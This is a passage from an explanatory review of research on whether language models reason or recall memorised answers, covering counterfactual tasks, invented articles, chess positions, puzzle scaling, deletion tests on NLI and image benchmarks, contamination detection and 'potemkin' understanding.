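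Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks. A model could score low just because it had misunderstood the instruction, so they included a simpler question with each task to check that the model understood the new rule. For addition, they asked the model which number comes next. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 got these percentages of two-digit sums right when told to think step by step.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
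|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which number comes next? | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly interpreted "base 9" correctly, yet got fewer than four in ten base-9 sums right. Practice explains the order of its scores across bases better than difficulty does. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 all the time, while hardly anybody uses 9 or 11. Difficulty is still harder to rule out than a misunderstanding of the base. Base 11 needs an extra digit and base-9 sums are slightly longer on average, so either could be harder than base 10. But by that reasoning base 16, which needs six extra digits, should be harder than base 11, and GPT-4 did better on it.

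Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on longer numbers. From two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. The researchers interpret the smaller drop in base 10 as an effect of memorisation, but a well-practised procedure would also hold up better as the numbers grow, even without memorised sums. GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored most of the four-digit sums, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

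As the last row of the table shows, sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Much of the initial gap was therefore a failure to use a procedure that the model could carry out after seeing examples. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under new rules if hurried, but would manage with enough time. They did not test people.

In another task, GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move chess opening was legal. It was right 87.8% of the time in ordinary chess and 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 correctly answered every check question about where the pieces now stood, so it is less likely that it did worse because it misunderstood the new setup.

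### Real subjects and invented ones

Another way to make a remembered answer fail is to keep the rules and replace the subject matter. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme, wrote 12 questions about each, and turned them into templates, much as GSM-Symbolic had done for short word problems. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones of the same type. Events had to stay in their original order, and related figures had to remain consistent. For example, if an article reports 14 casualties, 9 of them injured and 5 dead, the invented figures must also add up. They drew new numbers from a range around the old ones, which helps to keep the arithmetic about equally hard.

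Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules. Fifteen people then checked the drafts, and almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction. Each question received ten invented versions. For question *i*, the measure is

Δᵢ = (average score on the ten invented versions) − (score on the real version).

On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points on average. Over all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 95.7% on real articles and 92.3% on invented ones. Although this gap is small, the model made 1.78 times as many errors on the invented articles as on the real ones.

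Tighidet and colleagues then checked whether the models' wrong answers were remembered ones. When a model failed one of these reasoning questions about an invented article, it gave the answer that was true of the real article in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. They infer that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors. That seems right, but the figure shows little about how models answer questions about the real articles. An invented article doesn't mention the Apollo programme, so nothing in it prompts a model to recall facts about Apollo. A model could rely on memory whenever it reads about Apollo and still almost never give the real answer to a question about an invented article. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy was lowest when about half were new, so that real names appeared beside false facts, and it partly recovered when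 everything was invented.

The other question types help explain the drop in scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, but 1.7 on those whose answers stayed the same. Only three of the nine models lost a statistically significant amount on reasoning questions with unchanged answers. The invented articles are therefore not much harder to read in general. Other questions need no reasoning because the article states the answer. When those answers changed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points, almost as much as the 8.0 it lost on reasoning questions.

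These results suggest that memory helps models somewhat with real articles, by supplying or confirming an answer, but not with invented ones. They are weaker evidence that models reason worse about the invented articles. The comparison is also rough because the groups contain different questions.

### Chess positions with and without precedent

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models. Chess offers a way round this, because public databases show how often a position has occurred in serious play. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three groups of 500 positions:

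- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players.
- Intermediate positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them was in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

Pleiss and colleagues gave each position to general-purpose language models as a line of text and asked for the best move. (Sequence models trained only on chess games are a different case.) They scored the quality of a move with a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person. Centipawn loss is the value a move throws away, in hundredths of a pawn:

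loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1000).

An illegal move counts as 1,000. Move quality is hard to compare across groups, because good moves may be harder for anyone to find in strange positions. Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on illegal moves, since the rules are the same in every position.

| Illegal moves | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
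| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

(The GPT-5 figures use a second notation for the move, which every model supplied in the same reply.)

The rise is steep in all four rows, but unfamiliarity is not the only cause. Claude's replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 replies on unfamiliar positions reached that limit, usually because the model had started to reason in prose instead of giving a move. Excluding those replies, its rate is 54.3%.

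Check is a bigger problem, because a player whose king is under attack must deal with the attack at once, which rules out most moves. The player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. In unfamiliar positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% of the time otherwise. So although the rules are identical, one of the harder rules applies much more often in the unfamiliar positions. Unfamiliarity still matters, because even among positions without check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% in the intermediate group to 51.7% in the unfamiliar one, and the other models' rates rose too.

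No one has tested people on these positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which novices and experts had to detect checks on a board that showed the pieces as unfamiliar letters. The players slowed down but made errors less than 1% of the time. Detecting a check is easier than choosing a legal move from a line of text, so the result is only indirect support.

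Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly helps models exploit what they have memorised, because the reasoning reduced centipawn loss by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in unfamiliar ones. GPT-5's illegal moves are evidence against this. Moderate reasoning cut their rate from 65% to 12.4% in unfamiliar positions, which the model had almost certainly never seen. Most of its illegal moves at minimal effort therefore came from failing to apply rules that it could apply with more reasoning.

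### Puzzles that grow until models fail

Making a familiar puzzle bigger also defeats a remembered answer, since the solution for three pieces won't solve the puzzle with eight. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks it takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255.

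The reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this failure began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

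Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that Shojaee and colleagues had mistaken limits of the test for limits of the models. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen is plainly right that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that a model that recognised this scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes, but they point out that most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

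The argument about length is less clear. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a full solution needs roughly 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. For 13 disks that is 81,910, more than the 64,000 that the models could produce, so no model could have passed, however well it understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have removed everything above 12 disks. But 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing an output that broke off to avoid becoming too long. But a model that stops early should still give correct moves up to that point, and the failures that Shojaee and colleagues describe are mostly wrong moves well before the end, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for 8 disks.

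A constant error rate doesn't explain these failures, because the error rate rises with the size of the puzzle. Small slips do add up over a long answer. A model that goes wrong once in 40 moves on average will complete 255 moves without error about 0.16% of the time, which would look like a collapse even though its understanding of the puzzle had not changed. But the same error rate would give a perfect 31-move solution to the 5-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10.

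Both sides ran further tests. Models normally pick each token partly at random. Shojaee and colleagues switched this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1 and repeated the puzzles. The model still failed at 8 disks, where it had scored 18.2% with the randomness on. They also supplied the method for solving a second, less famous puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again saw no real improvement. Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials.

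Lawsen's version removes the length problem, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model can write one from memory without being able to track the disks. In the original version, a model gets no credit unless it makes hundreds of moves without an error. Showing a model an arrangement from the middle of a long solution and asking only for the next move would avoid both problems. The reply would take about ten tokens, and the model would have to work from the current positions of the disks.

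## Removing information the answer depends on

If the question about Anna reads "Anna has some apples and gives a few away. How many does she have left?", nobody can work out the answer. A system that still answers 7 has recalled the number, guessed it or used a shortcut, such as the fact that answers in this dataset tend to be small.

Researchers apply this idea to whole benchmarks by deleting something a person would need from every item, such as the nouns, one of two sentences or an image, and measuring how many items the system still answers correctly. A system that works out its answers should then do no better than guessing. If it does better, some of the questions can be answered without the deleted material, though the system may still use that material when it is there.

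### Sentence pairs with telltale words

Much of this research uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis. The answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither.

In MNLI, a widely used dataset, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and they often produced a contradiction by adding "not", "no" or "never". A negation word in the hypothesis therefore signals contradiction regardless of the premise. A simple classifier that sees only the hypotheses labels 54.3% of MNLI items correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. ANLI, a later dataset, uses hypotheses that people wrote to fool strong models, which left fewer such cues. The same kind of classifier labels 42% to 43% of ANLI items correctly.

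An invented item shows what different deletions do.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The committee approved the budget on Monday. | The committee never approved a budget. |
| Without nouns | The approved the on. | The never approved a. |
| Nouns and verbs only | committee approved budget Monday | committee approved budget |

If we remove the nouns, we can't tell who approved what, but "never" still suggests contradiction, which is the right answer. If we keep only the nouns and verbs, we lose "never" and the pair looks like entailment.

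### How much performance survives

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, made deletions like these for eight large language models and several older, smaller ones. To compare systems that start from different scores, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

RoBERTa, an older model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI's training items, scored 87.8% on the original test items and 72.8% without nouns. With chance at 33.3%,

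R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72%.

Simply dividing one score by the other would give 83%, because that ratio gives credit for guesses.

Deleting words can also push a model towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the original MNLI items and to 87% of those with the nouns deleted. Accuracy then understates how well the model still distinguishes between items with different correct answers. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the model's score for each possible answer, subtract that answer's average score over all items with the same edit, and pick the answer with the highest result.

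Suppose a model's scores for one item (the logarithms of its probabilities) are −0.6 for neutral, −1.1 for contradiction and −2.2 for entailment, so it answers "neutral". If the averages over all items are −0.5, −1.5 and −2.1, subtracting them leaves −0.1, 0.4 and −0.1, and the corrected answer is "contradiction". For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the correction raises R on MNLI from 22% to 49%. The corrected figure describes the information left in the model's scores, which may differ from what a user would see. If the favoured answer is "neutral", it may be a sensible reply to an unreadable pair.

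| Share of above-chance performance kept without nouns | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

Every system that answers directly kept far more on MNLI than on ANLI. Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, kept about as much on both, but it is a single model tested on 400 items per dataset. Its figures are uncorrected because its provider supplies no answer scores. Mistral's figures are also uncorrected, so its 36% may be too low.

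Removing numbers left the open-weight models with 96% to 98% of their performance on MNLI, but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. Models may have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied, or its cues may remain after the numbers are deleted. Or ANLI's questions may simply depend more on specific facts, so that any deletion does more damage there.

### Looking for test items in the training data

Researchers have several ways to check whether a model has met a test item, and all of them can mislead.

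Where the training data are public, researchers can search them for a test item's text, typically for a run of 13 words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of OLMo's training data and found the premises of 72% of items in ANLI's first round and 21% of items in MNLI, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset. ANLI's early premises come from Wikipedia, so the matches show that the training data included Wikipedia but are little evidence that they included the test questions.

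A search for exact strings also misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo 3's training data for items that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a competition set. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these near-copies.

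It is debatable whether all of them count as contamination. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might cover. But Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on rewritten items from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, with the items appearing about as often as near-copies do naturally. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR items that were not in the training data. In related experiments with heavier training, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks, although the comparison benchmark for MuSR was so hard that the model scored near chance on it anyway.

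If the training data are secret, researchers can look at the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes one such method, Min-K%, which averages the probabilities of the least likely tokens, usually the bottom 20%. A text seen in training should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. On a refined version, Min-K%++, OLMo 3 32B's most "familiar" scores were for the first two rounds of ANLI, which again probably reflects Wikipedia.

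In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested 13 such methods on models they had trained on about 2.5 million known examples, with some examples held back at random. Min-K%++ did best, with an average AUC of 0.558. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random training item above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Earlier evaluations often compared old web pages with new ones, so a method could score well by picking up on dates. Detection is easier when the same text appears many times in training, but most of the training text in *WildTrace* appeared only once or a few times, as is usual in large-scale training.

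Another check is to hide a word and have the model fill it in. Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43% to 70% of hidden words in the sentence-pair datasets, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and it was no higher for MNLI than for ANLI.

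A model can complete a long passage word for word without having been trained on that exact passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) identified the sequences a model could complete, removed them from its training data, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-copies that the filter missed, and others followed an easy pattern such as counting. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the model still completed about 1%.

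Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the string matches to test whether exposure during training makes an item more robust. In 80 comparisons between items with and without a premise in the training data, only 7 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 4, and the 7 differences were not all in the same direction, so exposure to the premises doesn't seem to help. They found too few hypotheses in the training data to test exposure to complete items.

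### New items in two styles

A more direct test needs items that no model can have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote hypotheses for them in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept an item only if the labels matched that answer. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without known cues. Another 52 items paired sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article, bringing the total to 368. A negation word appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of those written to avoid known cues.

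If memorisation explains why models stay accurate on MNLI after its nouns are deleted, their accuracy should fall when nouns are deleted from new items in either style. If the models rely on cues, they should do better on the new items in MNLI's style than on the others, and lose that advantage when the deletion removes the cue words.

| Share of above-chance performance kept | MNLI style | No known cues |
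|---|---|---|
| Without nouns (eight models) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Nouns and verbs only (seven models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model followed the pattern expected if models rely on cues, including the reversal in the lower row. The cue-free hypotheses are longer and so give models more words to use, but the extra length should have helped in the upper row too.

The known cues explain only part of the remaining performance, however. Models kept 37% to 57% of their performance on items without those cues, and the MNLI style added 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25 for Qwen3.8-27B. Memory of the items can't account for the rest. Some may come from unidentified cues, and some may be sound inference from the remaining words. For example, "rose sharply" and "fell sharply" contradict each other even if we don't know what rose or fell.

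The evidence from MNLI itself is more mixed. When nouns were missing, Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models lost less accuracy on items that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on other items. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier gets right. Its training data are secret, so it may have memorised some of MNLI.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed the evidence passages from the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Five models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so simple cues in the questions don't explain the models' performance. The models had most likely already learned the biology.

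They conclude that robustness to such deletions reflects the benchmark more than the model. The evidence supports this well for systems that answer directly, because models of very different sizes and training all changed in the same way when the items changed. All eight large models also got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right when nothing was missing, so a model that can exploit cues on MNLI may still be able to draw the inference when it has to. Grok's results are a reason not to extend the conclusion to reasoning models yet.

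### When failure suggests memory and when survival does

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, treat the opposite result as the sign of memorisation. They gave eight open models programming tasks from 19 benchmarks and edited each task in increasingly strong steps, by paraphrasing the instructions or renaming the variables in the code. They expect a model that has memorised the text to fail abruptly once the text stops matching, and a model that has learned the general pattern to decline gradually. Their measure is the largest drop between neighbouring steps:

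sensitivity = the maximum over *k* of (score at step *k* − score at step *k* + 1).

Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 give a sensitivity of 0.5, the largest drop between consecutive scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.75, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3 also fall from 0.9 to 0.3, but give a sensitivity of only 0.15 because the decline is even. The model StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on one set of programming problems, which Djiré and colleagues take as a sign of possible memorisation. Sensitivity was low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data. It was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws.

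Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the idea that if a model remembers an item, it should recognise it even with words missing. On that view, still answering correctly after the words are removed would be a sign of memory. Whether this interpretation is right depends on whether the edit removes information needed for the answer.

| How the system gets its answer | Question reworded | Needed information deleted |
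|---|---|---|
| Works it out | Right | Has to guess |
| Recalls it, but only from the exact text | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recalls it from a fragment of the text | Right | Right |
| Follows a cue that the edit leaves in place | Right | Right |
| Knows the fact from elsewhere | Right | Right |

When a model suddenly fails after an edit that keeps all the information it needs, such as renaming a variable, the failure suggests memorisation. Even then, Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a weak grasp of the task would fail in the same way. A model that still answers correctly after an edit shows signs of memorisation only if the edit removed essential information and the researchers have ruled out cues and general knowledge.

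Djiré and colleagues also note that a model may recall a text despite small changes if the text was repeated very often in training, and that this may have happened with Defects4J and CVEFixes. The low sensitivity values for these benchmarks therefore don't show that either is free of contamination. Sensitivity should also be reported with an accuracy score, since a model that gave the same verdict on every piece of code would have a sensitivity of zero.

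### Image questions without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described the missing image confidently and in detail.

Those percentages are not corrected for chance. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them. The simple ratio is 71%, but the retention formula subtracts the 20% expected from guessing and gives (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 57%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction to a small open model, which reduced the share of accuracy it kept from 83% to 27% on one benchmark and from 85% to 66% on another.

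Benchmarks differ in how much the image matters. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the image added between 1 and 77 percentage points. The paper argues that training encourages models to ignore images, because doing so carries almost no penalty when the question already predicts the answer. Ye and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on geometry problems with every picture replaced by plain grey. When tested with real pictures, this model improved about half as much as one trained with them.

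Asadi and colleagues name leaked test items as one cause of high scores without images, but they also show that a model can score well without either images or leaks. They took a small text-only model, released a year before a large chest X-ray benchmark, and trained it on that benchmark's public questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned regularities in the more than 570,000 examples of questions and answers it was trained on.

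Their remedy is to discard every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA. But three models guessing independently among five options would remove about 49% by luck (1 − 0.8³). The models also guessed wrong on all the remaining questions, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on them with the images, below chance.

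Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, where chance is 20%. Gu and colleagues suggest memorised answers as one possible reason. But when they replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, although the right answer was still on the list. A model that remembered the answer should still have picked it, so the original wrong options probably contained clues to the right one. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, likewise found that models beat chance on specialist exams when given only the answer options.

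GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same 175 questions without images, mostly because it refused to answer. Refusing is arguably the best response to a missing image, but it means the score doesn't measure how much the model relies on images when it has them. Replacing the image with a different one avoids this problem.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One system that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five models that received both text and image. The researchers then substituted another patient's X-ray. Three models kept 74% to 78% of their originally right answers when the correct answer was the same for the new X-ray, and changed 48% to 54% of them when it was the opposite. These models use the image,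 but they kept about half of their original answers when they should have changed them. Another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question.

Two patients' X-rays differ in many ways, so a model giving different answers for them doesn't show that it used the finding in question. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a narrower test, which erases only the lesion. Because models aren't normally given edited images, the test compares the result with those for an edited control and an unedited image without the lesion.

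## Whether a model's explanations, judgments and uses of a concept agree

One kind of test gives a model several tasks involving the same concept. Someone who knows what a haiku is can define the form, tell haikus from other poems, write one, correct a faulty one, and recognise their own poem as a haiku when they see it again. A system that has only memorised the definition should get the definition right and struggle with the rest. People usually take a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, but *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that this may mislead them when the explanation comes from a language model.

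### From defining a concept to using it

Mancoridis and colleagues based their test on keystones, small sets of questions that are enough to tell whether a person understands a concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere. Each such error is called a potemkin, after the sham villages of the same name. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. The researchers then asked it for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct, but GPT-4o gave a wrong answer.

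The main test used a correct definition as the keystone. It covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025 and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Besides defining each concept, the models had to judge whether examples were instances of it, generate an instance under extra conditions, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

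The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly, scaled so that guessing gives 1:

potemkin rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

Suppose a model defines slant rhyme correctly and then classifies seven of ten word pairs correctly. Guessing would get half right, so the model's potemkin rate is its error rate divided by the error rate of guessing, or 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Guessing doesn't help with generation or editing, so the rate for those tasks is the share of wrong answers.

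The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. The table shows their unscaled error rates when they then used those concepts. The figures for each domain are averages over the seven models.

| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
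| All concepts | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Potemkin rate, all concepts | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

### Objections to the potemkin rate

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all the numbers on the grounds that the scaling makes them look worse. Halving is right for classification but not for the other two tasks, whose numbers Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled. Two models have a rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples, with a standard error of zero, so all their answers were wrong.

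The LessWrong post's stronger objection is that a definition may not be a keystone even for people, since students memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They show mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they selected those examples for that purpose. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

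Correct definitions predict understanding somewhat better when combined with correct classifications. Mancoridis and colleagues counted a concept as understood if a model got ten further classification questions right. Models met this standard for 19% of the concepts they had defined correctly, and for 40% of those where they had also classified four examples correctly. The standard is strict, though, since a model that got each question right 85% of the time would meet it only about 20% of the time.

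Some of the generation failures may have little to do with the concept. For example, a model told to write a haiku about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity" could fail by leaving out the dialogue. One game theory template can require a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, which is impossible because two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game receive the same payoff. This flaw affects only one of the nine game theory concepts, so it can't explain most of the 71%.

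*KLEAR* (2026) found a similar gap using a Korean-language benchmark that keeps the required knowledge fixed while making it harder to apply. When the prompt supplies that knowledge, mistakes can't be due to missing facts. In that condition, all but one of eight models scored 83% to 100% at the middle level of difficulty, but the range at the highest level was 63% to 94%.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what characters in a story know or believe with how well they predict or judge the characters' behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on questions about what characters know or believe and 27.5% on questions about their behaviour. Further training and extra help in the prompt both narrowed such gaps. The gains from prompting suggest that models had an ability they were not using, whereas training may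 have taught them a new one.

### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model that misuses a concept may have one consistent misconception or several conflicting ideas. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true instance. The incoherence score is twice the share of answers that contradict how the model first presented the example, so 0 means full agreement and 1 is the score expected from random answers.

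The average score was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself on roughly three examples in ten. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. A low score shows that a model's answers agree with each other, but they can still be wrong. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables would accept all their own poems and score 0.

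Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test that needs no list of concepts. When a model answers a benchmark question correctly, it goes through four more steps:

1. It writes five new questions about the same concept.
2. It answers each one.
3. It writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it grades both versions as correct or incorrect.

In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins, which is right because their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents. But when Claude graded this answer, it marked the answer wrong.

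On average, the models graded 31% of answers differently from what the procedure expected, which gives a scaled potemkin rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, it must have made a mistake in either answering or grading, and the test misses cases where it wrongly accepts a bad answer. The argument works for counting mistakes, but not every mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept. The model may have miscalculated, or its "subtle error" may have left the answer correct.

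The two measures can also differ sharply. For example, o3-mini has an incoherence score of 0.03 but a potemkin rate of 0.66 on the automatic test, which puzzles the LessWrong critic. One likely reason is that spotting a deliberately subtle error is much harder for a model than recognising an example it chose itself. The grading instructions also allow "correct" only if the answer and its reasoning are completely right.

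### The rule behind a right answer

A rule that a model has to infer from a new puzzle is harder to memorise than the definition of a familiar concept. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 simpler puzzles of this kind from ConceptARC, which groups them by concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. The team then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or incorrect.

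In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples but gives the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers and take the second smallest. This happened to give the right grid, so the answer gets full credit when it is scored on accuracy.

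When o3 received the grids as numbers and could run Python code, it got 75.6% of the puzzles right, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. So o3 gave both the correct grid and the intended rule on about 55% of all puzzles.

With images, accuracy had the opposite fault.

| Puzzles shown as images | Right grid | Intended rule |
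|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture, and an answer grid counts as correct only if every cell matches. A model could therefore find the rule and still get the answer grid wrong.

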